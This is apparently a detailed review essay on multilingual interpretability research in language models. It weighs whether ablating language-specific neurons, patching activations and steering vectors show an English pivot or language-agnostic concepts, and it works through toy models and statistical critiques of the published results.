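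The same limit could protect English. Suppose the next English word has a probability of 0.7 and the most probable Spanish alternative has 0.2. If ablation changes these to 0.5 and 0.4, a model that always picks the most probable token still writes the English word. Accuracy does not change, but the word's contribution to the product used to calculate perplexity grows by a factor of 1.4.

If language neurons mainly control output, removing them should harm other languages as little as English on tasks that require no writing. Mondal and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained Llama 3.1 on English examples of two tasks, then set the LAPE neurons of other languages to zero. In the first task, the model only had to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy barely changed, falling from 80.5% to 79.8% in Vietnamese, from 75.0%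 to 74.4% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 68.5% in Urdu.

In the second task, the model had to answer with a passage from a text. The share of exact matches fell from 41% to 32% in Vietnamese, from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese. Le and Li's multiple-choice tests, where no language lost much accuracy without its LAPE neurons, fit the same pattern. The tasks differ in more than the kind of answer they require, so this evidence is only suggestive.

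The simplest control is to score the numerical answer and its language separately. If French accuracy recovers when correct answers written in English are counted, the French neurons mostly controlled the output language. Researchers could also ask for an English answer to a French question, or supply the first sentence of the answer in French.

Perplexity needs a similar control. If an ablation moves a share s of the probability from French words to English ones but leaves the model's relative preferences among French words unchanged, perplexity on French text is multiplied by 1/(1 − s), so moving half the probability doubles it. For Thai, Bengali or Russian, researchers could recalculate the probabilities using only tokens in the right script. Any damage that then disappears came from the model choosing the wrong language.

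### What the tests can detect

How small a loss MGSM can detect depends on the standard error, which for an accuracy p measured on n problems is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.756 × 0.244/250) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 percentage points at the English baseline of 75.6%. A 95% interval runs from about 70% to 81%.

This overstates the uncertainty of a before-and-after comparison, because the intact and damaged models attempt the same problems. The uncertainty depends on how many answers change. If ten correct answers become wrong and five wrong ones become right, accuracy falls by 2 points with a standard error of about 1.5, which could easily be chance. If six correct answers become wrong and none improve, the fall is only slightly larger, but chance would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time. Reporting the changes problem by problem would make "negligible" more precise without further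 experiments.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the ablations on MSVAMP. Accuracies on it are multiples of 0.1 points, which is consistent with 1,000 problems per language. With that many problems, the standard error at the English baseline of 77.0% would be about 1.3 points. Sampling error cannot explain why the other languages lose so much more accuracy than English, and English has more room to fall because its baseline is high.

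Perplexity can detect smaller changes than accuracy can because it uses every token. Tang and colleagues measured it on a million tokens per language. English perplexity rose by 0.4% after the LAPE ablation in Llama 3.1 8B, and by 10% in Zeng and colleagues' experiment. Verma and colleagues zeroed the neurons in Llama-3.2-1B that LAPE selected on both normal and shuffled text, and perplexity rose by 12% in English and 179% in Hindi. Removing matched random neurons lowered perplexity by 5% in English and raised it by 6% in Hindi. A rise of 10 or 12% in perplexity might well leave mathematics accuracy unchanged.

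Perplexity can mislead as well. When Verma and colleagues gave Hindi neurons their English averages, perplexity fell to 0.31 times its original value in the 1B model. They attribute this to the switch into fluent English, which makes sense if they scored the model's own output, since a switch to English should make a fixed Hindi text harder to predict. In Llama-3-8B, a similar ablation multiplied perplexity by 7.74. Giving English neurons their Hindi averages in the 1B model raised English perplexity by 50%, but here too the replacement may add a Hindi signal as well as remove an English one.

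### Which explanations can hold together

The explanations make different predictions about three experiments:

| Explanation | Same number of neurons removed for each language | Shared neurons removed | Answers in any language accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | English loses less | English loses heavily | English still loses less |
| Dose | English loses as much as the others | No clear prediction | English still loses less |
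| Redundancy | English loses less until its substitutes are gone | English loses less at first | English still loses less |
| Default output | English loses less | No clear prediction | The others lose about as little as English |

Most of these explanations can be true at once. English could depend mainly on shared neurons, have a short list of English-specific neurons for that reason, and also be the model's default output language. Selection and redundancy make opposite predictions about removing the shared neurons, but each could hold for different functions. For example, English grammar might have many neurons that can substitute for one another, while arithmetic depends on a few shared neurons.

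The number of neurons removed cannot explain every case, because English also loses less when its set of neurons is as large as the other languages' sets. Measurement error cannot explain every case either, because the gap appears in perplexity as well as in accuracy. The default-output explanation fails if it means that no component favours English as the output language, because Liu and colleagues found attention heads whose removal stopped Mistral from summarising Vietnamese articles in English. The neurons that Rahmanisa and colleagues tested are also evidence against that version.

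No published comparison between languages tests redundancy properly. A combination of selection and default output seems the most likely explanation, since selection follows from how the detectors work and default output fits the small losses on tasks that require no writing. Default output would also be the easiest to check, because rescoring Zhang and colleagues' mathematics answers without the language condition would need no new ablations.

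## Why shared neurons do not reveal whether the model uses English

If selection explains much of the English exception, then English relies mainly on neurons that every language shares, and the detectors leave those neurons off the English list. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the neurons are shared because English is a pivot. That claim needs separate evidence, because languages could share neurons in the same way in a model with no pivot language.

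### Two accounts of the same neurons

Shared neurons would fire for every language whether they process something close to English or a language-agnostic format. Suppose that training builds neurons for processing English and that the model then learns to use them for other languages. It would turn a French question into something close to English and process it with the neurons it uses for English questions. Alternatively, the shared neurons may be language-agnostic, meaning that they work in a format no closer to English than to French or Thai. The model would then have to convert every language, including English, into that format.

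| Observation | Other languages borrow English neurons | Shared neurons are language-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors find few English-specific neurons | The neurons English uses fire for every language, so they don't count as English | Shared neurons do most of the work, and English needs few others |
| Removing the English-specific neurons does little harm to English | The borrowed neurons are still there | The language-agnostic neurons are still there |
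| Removing the shared neurons harms every language | Every language passes through English | Every language passes through the common format |

An observation that is equally likely on both accounts is no reason to prefer either, however many models it appears in.

The language-agnostic account needs an extra assumption to explain the first two rows. If the model converts every language into a neutral format, English should need about as many conversion neurons as French. It could need fewer if English is easier to convert, perhaps because so many English words are single tokens, or if the model writes English by default. Both are plausible for a model trained mostly on English, so the small number of English neurons is at most weak evidence for a pivot.

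### A toy model

A hypothetical model answers a single question, what the opposite of "big" is, in English, French and Thai. It has four neurons, which add fixed amounts to the scores of the three correct words, "small", "petit" and "เล็ก". An unrelated word always scores 3.5, and the model outputs the highest-scoring word. The table describes two versions of this model. The same neurons fire on the same prompts in both.

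| Neuron | Fires on | Adds in the pivot version | Adds in the language-agnostic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | English, French, Thai | 4 to "small" | 3 to each of the three words |
| English | English | 1 to "small" | 1 to "small" |
| French | French | 6 to "petit" | 3 to "petit" |
| Thai | Thai | 6 to "เล็ก" | 3 to "เล็ก" |

In the pivot version, the French and Thai neurons translate "small", and they fire only if the shared neuron has already added it. In the language-agnostic version, the score for "small" includes a constant 1, which represents the model's tendency to write in English.

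On the English prompt, "small" scores 5 in both versions. Without the English neuron it scores 4, and both versions still output it. On the French prompt, "petit" scores 6 and "small" scores 4, so removing the French neuron makes both versions answer in English. Without the shared neuron, no correct word reaches 3.5 in any language, and both versions output the unrelated word. The two versions therefore give the same answers under every ablation, and both show the English exception.

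Without the head start, removing the English neuron from the language-agnostic version would leave "small" with a score of 3, and English would fail just as French does.

The answer to the pivot question depends on which words the shared neuron boosts most. In a real model, the direction of the neuron's row of W2 determines this. LAPE ignores that row, and PLND uses its length but not its direction. In an intermediate case, a shared neuron that added 4 to "small" and 2 to each of the other words would resemble the concept space that Wendler and colleagues proposed, which belongs to no language but lies closest to English. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to examine or change what the shared neurons add, not just when they fire.

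### Sparing the neurons that overlap with English

Zhao and colleagues tried to show that the neurons English shares with other languages are not language-agnostic. They tested Mistral on MGSM mathematics problems in English and five other languages. In their main ablation, they removed each language's neurons everywhere except in the attention blocks of the middle layers. They then repeated the ablation while sparing the neurons that also belonged to English, and again while sparing only those that belonged to every language, which make up 0.02% of the model's neurons.

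| Neurons removed | English accuracy | Average accuracy in the other languages | Loss in the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 26.3 | – |
| The language's own neurons | 46.2 | 18.3 | 8.0 |
| The same, sparing the overlap with English | 45.8 | 20.2 | 6.1 |
| The same, sparing the overlap of all languages | 45.6 | 18.7 | 7.6 |

They reason that if the overlapping neurons handled general comprehension and logic, sparing them would have protected the other languages. Accuracy still fell by 6.1 points, so they conclude that these neurons are just a subset of the language-specific ones.

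This doesn't follow, because answering a French question may require both general neurons and French ones. In both versions of the toy model, removing the French neuron ruins the French answer even though the shared neuron is untouched. The 6.1 points measure the importance of the neurons that Zhao and colleagues removed. A better estimate of what the spared neurons contribute is the accuracy restored by sparing them, which was 1.9 points for the overlap with English and 0.4 for the overlap of all languages. With 250 problems in each of five languages, those gains are about 24 and 5 problems out of 1,250, and the smaller one could easily be chance.

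The English scores support the paper's conclusion better than its own argument does. The main ablation removed neurons that English shares with each of the other languages, and English accuracy stayed at 46%. If those neurons did general reasoning, removing them should have lowered English accuracy. By the same logic, they are not English reasoning neurons that the model also uses for other languages, since removing those would also have lowered English accuracy.

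All three ablations also spared the neurons most worth testing, those in the attention blocks of the middle layers, where Zhao and colleagues believe reasoning takes place. On the general-knowledge test, removing other languages' neurons from those blocks hurt English even more than the languages the neurons were supposed to serve. This could happen whether the neurons support reasoning in English or reasoning that doesn't depend on any particular language.

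They suggest that the truly language-agnostic neurons are ones that PLND does not select at all. This could be true of neurons with a narrow function, because PLND selects only neurons that matter on every document in a language. A neuron for arithmetic may contribute almost nothing on a web page without numbers, and one such page is enough to exclude it. But PLND would select a neuron that matters on every document, even if it matters in every other language too.

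### Shared neurons as "abstract thought"

Three of the five researchers on that study also worked on *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues. That paper uses nearly the same detection method but reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that newer models do much of their processing in a space that is not specific to any language.

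For each of six languages (English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German), the researchers selected neurons that made a large enough difference on every one of 1,000 sentences. Neurons selected for all six languages are shared. They call a language's remaining neurons exclusive, although by their formula a neuron selected for five of the six languages is also exclusive. They then compared the sizes of the two groups:

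shared ratio = number of shared neurons / average number of exclusive neurons per language

To compare how much the groups matter, they removed each in turn and measured the rise in perplexity, ΔPPL:

importance = (ΔPPL without the shared neurons / number of shared neurons) / (ΔPPL without the exclusive neurons / number of exclusive neurons)

They calculated this for each language and combined the results into a language-agnostic score:

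score = log(1 + average importance over the languages)

If ablating a shared neuron does as much damage as ablating an exclusive one, the importance is 1 and the score is log 2, or about 0.69.

They applied these measures to 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each group of neurons made up very roughly 0.3% of the total. Within a series of similarly sized models, newer generations had higher shared ratios and did better on multilingual tests, with an average correlation of 0.92. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because some series contain only two or three models, and two points always lie on a straight line.

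The language-agnostic score was around 1 in early models such as LLaMA-1 and Qwen1.5, equivalent to an importance of about 1.7. It was much higher in recent models such as Qwen2.5, where removing the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than removing the exclusive ones. Removing equal numbers of random neurons had almost no effect. Chen and colleagues argue that the two groups would be equally important if they did the same kind of work, so the shared neurons must have taken on more fundamental functions, such as reasoning and generalisation.

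That may be right, but a model with an English pivot would also have very important shared neurons. In the toy model, removing the shared neuron lowers the score of "small" on the English prompt by 4 in the pivot version and by 3 in the language-agnostic version. Removing the English neuron lowers it by 1 in both. The pivot version would therefore get the higher "language-agnostic" score.

Using perplexity also exaggerates the difference between the groups. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10, and removing the shared neurons raises its average loss by 6, while removing the same number of exclusive neurons raises it by 1. Perplexity rises by about 4,024 in the first case and 17.2 in the second. The importance is the ratio of these rises, 234, although the loss rose only six times as much. Qin and colleagues point out that perplexity is highly sensitive to localised disruptions because it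 is an exponential. A single language can also determine the score, because importance is averaged across languages before the logarithm is taken. If the importance is 1,000 in one language and 1 in the other five, the score is 5.1, while a model with an importance of 1 in all six would score 0.69.

Chen and colleagues also trained only one group of neurons at a time, on 100,000 general documents per language. The table shows the average change in MGSM accuracy, in percentage points, across the five non-English languages.

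| Model | Language-agnostic score | Shared neurons trained | Exclusive neurons trained | Random neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Low | +3.1 | +4.2 | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medium | +5.7 | +3.6 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | High | +0.3 | +4.0 | −0.6 |

They think that training the shared neurons did so little for the largest model because those neurons had become language-agnostic and had little left to learn. But if the shared neurons were English ones, they would have been trained even more, since most of the training text was in English. The neurons that convert other languages into English would then have the most room to improve, which also fits the results for the largest model.

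A more multilingual model may not always share more neurons between languages. Zhao and colleagues found much less overlap between languages in BLOOMZ, an older model that supports 46 languages, than in Mistral or Vicuna. They attribute this to the languages in BLOOMZ being more independent of one another.

### Finding neurons with English prompts

In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from shared neurons, that the neurons are English. They looked for neurons in Llama-2 that respond to a type of fact, such as who runs a company or which country a landmark is in. They gave the model English prompts about 12 such relations and, for each relation, picked the 3,000 feed-forward neurons that best distinguished its prompts from the others, using the same ranking method as Kojima and colleagues. They count each column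 of the three feed-forward matrices as a neuron, so 3,000 is about 0.36% of the feed-forward neurons in the 7B model.

Switching these neurons off lowered accuracy on new questions about the same relation, even when they involved different people, companies or places. Switching off 3,000 random neurons changed little. The researchers then translated the test questions into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese and switched off the same neurons. Accuracy fell in nearly all the languages for most relations.

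This is better evidence of sharing than a rise in perplexity, because the damage was fairly specific. On average, removing 3,000 neurons for one relation had little effect on the other relations, so the removal did not break the model as a whole. A neuron that helps the model recall company bosses in both English and German does something that doesn't depend on the words of either language.

But Liu, Chen and colleagues explain the result by saying that the model translates its input into English in the middle layers, so removing "English" neurons disrupts a space that all the languages share. The only reason to call these neurons English is that the researchers found them with English prompts. In both versions of the toy model, a search with either English or French prompts would find the shared neuron. If the researchers had used French prompts, they could have called the same neurons French.

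Measures of overlap have a similar limitation. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) takes the 500 neurons that respond most selectively to a concept in each language and calculates

overlap = (number of neurons in both languages' top 500) / 500

On average, any two languages shared about 83 of their most selective neurons, or a sixth. English overlaps with French exactly as much as French overlaps with English, so the overlap can't show whether one language borrowed from the other. The other five-sixths of the neurons differed, so models may represent even a single concept partly with different neurons in different languages.

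### Sharing because the texts look alike

Some neurons may fire in every language for more mundane reasons. Chinese and Thai web pages contain numerals, brand names in Latin letters and stray English words, and every text in any language has a first token. Chen and colleagues' selection rule would favour neurons that respond to these features, because a neuron must matter on every sentence to qualify. A neuron that responds to the first token could qualify in all six languages without being specific to English or indicating abstract thought.

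The wording of a task can also make neurons look shared. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, gave BLOOMZ-7B the same questions in ten languages and recorded which neurons fired on the last token. They call a neuron all-shared if it fired in all ten. Far more neurons were all-shared on XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, than on questions about capital cities. The XNLI prompt shown in the paper is in English, and its answer options are "true", "false" and "inconclusive". If they used this prompt for every language, the model was about to write the same English word each time, and that alone would make many of the same neurons fire. This can't be the whole explanation, since a third task had many all-shared neurons even though its questions and answers were in the language being tested.

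Related languages and languages with a common script often share neurons too. Rahmanisa and colleagues found that the LAPE neurons for Indonesian and Malay overlapped strongly in a model for Southeast Asian languages. They also found some overlap between Chinese and Japanese, among French, Italian and Portuguese, and between French and Haitian Creole. But Vietnamese overlapped moderately with Thai, which has a different script, and Quechua, Swahili and Haitian Creole overlapped although they are unrelated. The researchers suggest languages with little training text may rely on more general neurons.

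Chinese shows how a language can share most of its neurons with other languages without being a pivot. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that 93.3% of the neurons associated with Chinese in Llama 3.1 8B also belong to at least one other language. Of all the Chinese neurons, 57.6% are shared only with Japanese. Shared characters and vocabulary are a likelier explanation for this overlap than Llama working in Chinese.

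English may likewise share some neurons with other languages because of its alphabet and vocabulary, but the alphabet alone doesn't seem to be enough. When Verma and colleagues wrote non-Latin languages such as Hindi in Latin letters, the neurons they identified for the romanised text had almost no overlap with those for English, even in larger models that could translate the text reasonably well. Shared words and word fragments may matter more, since English has many in common with French and Spanish but few with romanised Hindi.

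Verma and colleagues conclude that these models have no unified internal language. However, they studied only neurons selected by LAPE, which discards the neurons that would make up a language-agnostic core, so their results can't rule out such a core.

Wang and colleagues found that neuron sharing was less closely connected to the languages' form or family. On the questions about capital cities, German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French in the upper layers, and on XNLI it shared more with Russian than with French. The difference in method probably explains the different results. LAPE identifies neurons that favour certain languages over a large body of text, while Wang and colleagues recorded whichever neurons fired as the model answered one question. Almost no neuron kept the same classification across all the questions in a task, so a neuron may be shared for one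 question and specific to a language for the next.

### Breaking the model altogether

Removing shared neurons may harm every language simply because the model stops working. Wang and colleagues' ablation of BLOOMZ is an example. The table shows accuracy on XNLI, which has three possible answers.

| Neurons set to zero | Share of all neurons | English | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53.8 | 41.8 | 51.1 |
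| All-shared | 9.9% | 16.7 | 3.5 | 14.5 |
| Active in some languages | 10.3% | 52.9 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| Active in one language | 3.1% | 53.7 | 41.7 | 49.3 |
| Active in none | 76.7% | 36.6 | 31.6 | 23.5 |
| Random | 15% | 53.1 | 41.8 | 50.4 |

A model that could no longer reason but still picked one of the three answers would score about 33%. Without the all-shared neurons, BLOOMZ scored 16.7% in English and 3.5% in German, so it was probably no longer giving valid answers most of the time. It scored higher in English after losing about three-quarters of its neurons, whether those were the ones that had not fired (36.6%) or a random selection (36.0%). The model therefore needs the all-shared neurons, but these scores don't show whether it needs them for reasoning, following the instructions or just producing words. Wang and colleagues say that how these neurons work remains unclear.

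The random ablation is also a weak control. Around three-quarters of the neurons in a random set did not fire in any language on a typical question, so removing them has little effect. A fairer control would remove equally active neurons. The English exception does not appear in this experiment, because removing the neurons active in one language did almost no harm to any of the languages shown except Chinese, which lost 1.8 points.

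Very small ablations can do this kind of general damage. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that LLaMA-2's perplexity was 8.09 after removing the single highest-ranked dimension from its attention layers, and 5.86 after removing a random one. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports a far larger effect from setting a few individual weights to zero, which multiplied the perplexity of OLMo-1B, a small open model, by 3,663. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model can therefore become nearly useless at predicting text and still answer most multiple-choice questions on a test correctly.

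Nothing suggests that these weights encode abstract thoughts. The study links their importance to unusually large activations, whose pattern depends on the model family. But neurons that produce such activations would probably matter for every sentence in every language, so Chen and colleagues' method may well classify them as shared. Removing just a few of them might cause much of the damage attributed to the whole group. Removing the shared neurons in order of importance would show whether a few of them account for most of the damage.

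Cui, Sun and colleagues faced the same problem in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026). They identified parameters in six models that were important for English, Chinese and French, and zeroed the top 1% of them. They tested how well the models' internal vectors predicted brain scans of people listening to *The Little Prince* in one of the three languages. The correlation between predicted and actual brain activity fell by 60% on average. Zeroing parameters important for a single language had smaller effects, which were strongest for native speakers of that language.

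Removing the shared parameters raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B on English text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Giving equal probability to every token in the model's vocabulary of roughly 150,000 would result in a perplexity of about 150,000. The damaged model's perplexity was about 25 times higher, which means it was confidently predicting the wrong tokens. Its vectors for the three languages also stopped forming separate clusters. If the ablation had removed only language-agnostic reasoning, one would expect the model to still tell English from Chinese.

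Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of brain prediction could partly reflect this general collapse. They also say that "core" means only that the parameters are consistently important across the three languages, which does not guarantee a single language-agnostic algorithm. They propose varying how many parameters are removed, and comparing ablations that remove different parameters but damage the model's overall language ability equally. The second proposal would be especially useful for the shared neurons, because if two ablations raise perplexity by the same amount but only one ruins arithmetic in every language, general damage can't explain the difference.

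*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a more selective result. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct how heat aging affects a rubber band. They then removed either the 5% of neurons that contributed most to language tasks or the 5% that contributed most to physical reasoning. Without the language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. Without the physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences with the wrong physics. This is one question in one language, but neither ablation broke the model, and each impaired a different ability. If the physics neurons were also necessary for the same question in Thai, that would be good evidence that they are shared and do something other than language. Even then, those neurons could be operating on a representation close to English.

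## Experiments that can tell an English pivot from language-agnostic computation

Because the ablation results fit both an English pivot and language-agnostic computation, researchers need other experiments to distinguish them. They can try to change the concept a model is processing without changing the language of its answer. They can take the same concept from English and French text and compare how strongly each version influences a French answer. They can also look for English words or grammar inside the model while it writes in another language.

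There is also a third possibility, that each language has concepts of its own and the model translates directly between them. The three accounts differ in what they predict:

| Experiment | Separate concepts for each language | English pivot | Language-agnostic concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a concept taken from a prompt in another language | Works poorly | Works | Works |
| Insert a concept averaged over several languages | Works worse still | Works | Works |
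| Steer French text with a vector made from English text | Worse than a French vector | Better than a French vector | As good as a French vector |
| Train on equal amounts of several languages, without English | Little sharing | Less sharing, as no language dominates | As much sharing as with English |

Inserting and averaging concepts can therefore show that languages share concepts, but not whether the shared concepts are English ones.

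### Moving a concept between prompts

Activation patching copies a vector from one run of a model into another run. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied it to Llama 2 7B with pairs of translation prompts, each containing five solved examples. In their illustration, one prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the other asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". The procedure has three steps:

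1. Run the model on the book prompt and save the residual-stream vector at the last token after layer j.
2. Run the model on the lemon prompt, and at layer j replace the vector at its last token with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, then record the probabilities of "book" and "lemon" in Italian and in Chinese.

They repeated this for every layer and averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts.

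| Layer patched | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

"Lemon" in Italian is not the correct answer to either prompt. It appears because, by layer 12, the vector at the last token encodes the output language but not yet the concept. Patching at that layer changes the language from Chinese to Italian, while later attention blocks still copy the concept of lemon from the rest of the prompt. From about layer 17, the vector also encodes the concept, so patching replaces both the language and the concept.

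The order in which language and concept appear seems to depend on the task and the model. Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual recall that found the opposite order. Qian and Scherrer's result for Gemma 3 4B also differs, because a target language other than English took effect after the content.

This experiment changes the language without changing the concept. To do the reverse, Dumas and colleagues patched the last token of the word to be translated, instead of the last token of the prompt, at layer j and every later layer. When j was 15 or lower, the model output the Chinese word for "book".

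The model might still hold a specifically German "book" and have separate machinery for translating German into Chinese. Averaging tests this. Suppose the vector for a word is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language:

z(book, German) = z(book) + z(German)

The average over five input languages is then

z(book) + [z(German) + z(Dutch) + z(Chinese) + z(Spanish) + z(Russian)] / 5

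so the concept survives and only the language parts blend. If there were no common z(book), the average would be a mixture of five different things, and machinery built for one pair of languages should handle it badly. In fact, averaging made the correct Chinese word more probable than patching from a single prompt did. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages did not have this effect, so the gain came from combining languages.

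Dumas and colleagues compare the gain from averaging to a majority vote. One way averaging could help is by resolving ambiguous words. The Spanish "muñeca" can mean "wrist" or "doll", but the German "Puppe" does not mean "wrist", so averaging the two would favour the meaning "doll".

The average also worked for longer answers. When they inserted it into a prompt asking for a dictionary definition, Llama 2 wrote definitions about as close to the reference ones as when they gave it the word itself. They report that the translation result also holds in six other models, including Llama 2 70B and the more multilingual Aya 23 8B.

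This is strong evidence against separate concepts for each language, at least for simple words, but no evidence against an English pivot. If Llama converted the German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian words into something close to the English "book", their average would also be close to "book", and averaging would still remove noise. The equation allows z(book) to lie next to the English word.

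Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Such words might be a better test of a pivot, because a model that works close to English words should be worse at representing a concept that English has no word for.

### Swapping features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers have made similar changes in Anthropic's proprietary model Claude 3.5 Haiku by altering features instead of whole vectors. These features are units in a second network trained to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward blocks. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes them easier to interpret than neurons.

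The model received the prompt *The opposite of "small" is* in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for smallness and for antonyms led to features for largeness, while other features tracked the language of the prompt. Of the 27 features classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. But only 10 appeared in all three simplified diagrams of what drove the answer, so the computations overlap but are not identical.

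When they then replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the smallness features with features for "hot", also from English, Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the features that tracked the language changed the language of the answer. The synonym swap required six times the features' normal activation, so the features they found probably account for only part of the computation. The swap began to succeed at about the same strength, roughly four times normal, in all three languages. If English features had to be converted before they could affect French or Chinese, one might expect those languages to need a stronger intervention.

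English had an advantage at the output. The shared features for largeness often had stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. French and Chinese answers depended more on additional features that promote a particular word in a particular language. The paper describes this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output.

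This evidence favours language-agnostic computation fairly strongly, but only for a few simple prompts in one model. It also suggests how English performance could stay intact after English-specific neurons are ablated. The language-agnostic version of the toy model needed a head start for English to produce the exception, and a stronger direct connection from shared features to English words would provide one. But shared features that favour "large" over "grand" also fit Wendler and colleagues' concept space.

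### Steering with English vectors

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, tested whether English has more influence than other languages. They used steering, which adds a vector v to the residual stream while the model writes:

h ← h + γv

where γ sets the strength. A vector for love, for example, could be the model's internal vector for "love" minus the one for "hate". They made such vectors for 72 words in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, with ten example sentences per word in each language. They then tried to bring each word into sentences that the model was writing, using a second vector to keep the output in the intended language. A trial succeeded if the sentence contained the word and the text remained coherent.

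Schut and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B, Mixtral-8x22B and Aya-23-35B. In general, vectors made from English sentences worked best, even better than vectors made from sentences in the language the model was writing. They argue that if the concept space were universal, vectors from all languages should work about equally well. They conclude that the models choose the main words of a sentence in a space close to English.

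English vectors might also work better because they are more accurate. A model that understands English best could extract a language-agnostic concept more reliably from ten English sentences than from ten Dutch ones. Tokenization may add to this, since the test words in Llama-3.1-70B average 1.39 tokens in English and between 1.80 and 2.12 in the other languages. One could use more sentences for the other languages until their vectors are equally reliable, or steer with an average over several languages. If English vectors still worked better, the case for a pivot would be much stronger. Schut and colleagues also mention concurrent work in which English vectors did only as well as those from the target language, or slightly better.

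The logit lens showed a further sign of English. As the models wrote 720 sentences, the English equivalents of nouns and verbs often appeared in earlier layers. In Llama and Aya, the equivalents of prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom did. Mandarin gives the clearest comparison between models because none of the test words has the same spelling in English. The English equivalent appeared for 71% of Mandarin words in Gemma, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya, which supports the most languages of the four. The models also differ in size and architecture, so training on more languages may not be the only reason for Aya's lower figure.

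Another of their experiments points the other way. They took the internal vectors for a question about a country's capital in two languages and mixed them in different proportions:

α × h(Dutch question) + (1 − α) × h(English question)

The mixed vectors led to correct answers about as often as the original ones, and accuracy moved gradually from one language's level to the other's. This suggests that the languages share a representation of the fact. The models tended to answer in English. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence of an English-centred space, but a language-agnostic model that defaults to English output would also tend to answer in English.

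The steering result moderately favours an English pivot in all four models. It is the most direct evidence that English has more causal influence.

### English words in French word order

If a model first composed its answer in English, the words should appear in English order. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) tests this with phrases that languages order differently. In English and Dutch, the word for "green" comes before the word for "car", while in French it comes after ("voiture verte").

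The study patched a run that was translating "the green car" into French with vectors from a run translating "the red chair" into Dutch. The next word can then differ in its language, its concept and its place in the phrase. In Llama 3 8B, the three changed at different layers:

| Patched from layer | Next word | What came from the Dutch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | "voiture" (car) | Nothing |
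| 14 | "verte" (green) | Word order |
| 17 | "groene" (green) | Word order and language |
| 19 | "rode" (red) | Word order, language and concept |

In eight of nine combinations of three models and three sentence types, word order changed first, then language, then concept. The effect on word order alone was small. On these noun phrases, patching raised the probability of a word like "verte" by at most 0.09 in Llama, 0.10 in Aya Expanse 8B and 0.02 in mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. For the other two sentence types in mGPT, the increase rounded to zero, so the sequence of changes there means little.

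When Llama translated the German phrase for "the red apple" into French, the logit lens showed that its middle layers favoured the English word "apple" over "red". French puts the noun before this adjective, while English and German put it after. When Llama translated from French into German, the English adjective came first instead. So the model had settled on the word order of the target language while the word still looked English. *Separating Syntax from Language* concludes that English works as a "conceptual anchor rather than a syntactic one".

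This counts against the idea that Llama and Aya Expanse write an English sentence internally and then translate it. It also fits Schut and colleagues' finding that English shows up more for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words. But the lens was applied where the model predicts its next word, and a model translating from a full English sentence would also have to select the next word there. The whole phrase could still be present in English at other positions in the prompt. The result is compatible with concepts being represented close to English words, so it narrows the pivot account without refuting it.

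The lens showed no English in the inner layers of mGPT, which was trained on a balanced mix of languages. One would expect this if the English signal comes from the training mix. However, mGPT is also much smaller than the other two models and produced weaker effects throughout.

### Neurons that move vectors into a shared space

These experiments change whole vectors, features or attention heads. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue return to feed-forward neurons and look for those that move a sentence between the space of its own language and a shared space. They score a neuron by how much closer its contribution brings the residual stream to the centre C of the target space:

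score = average of [cos(h + a_j w_j, C) − cos(h, C)]

Here h is the vector just before the feed-forward block, a_j is the neuron's activation and w_j is its row of W2. Unlike LAPE, this score uses the direction of what the neuron adds.

They searched the first 20 layers for neurons that move vectors into the shared space, and the last 12 for neurons that move them out. Removing the outward neurons produced gibberish or answers in another language, and these neurons tended to be language-specific. The inward neurons mostly were not, except for Japanese. The language-specific neurons that other methods find near the end of a model may therefore often convert shared representations into a particular language.

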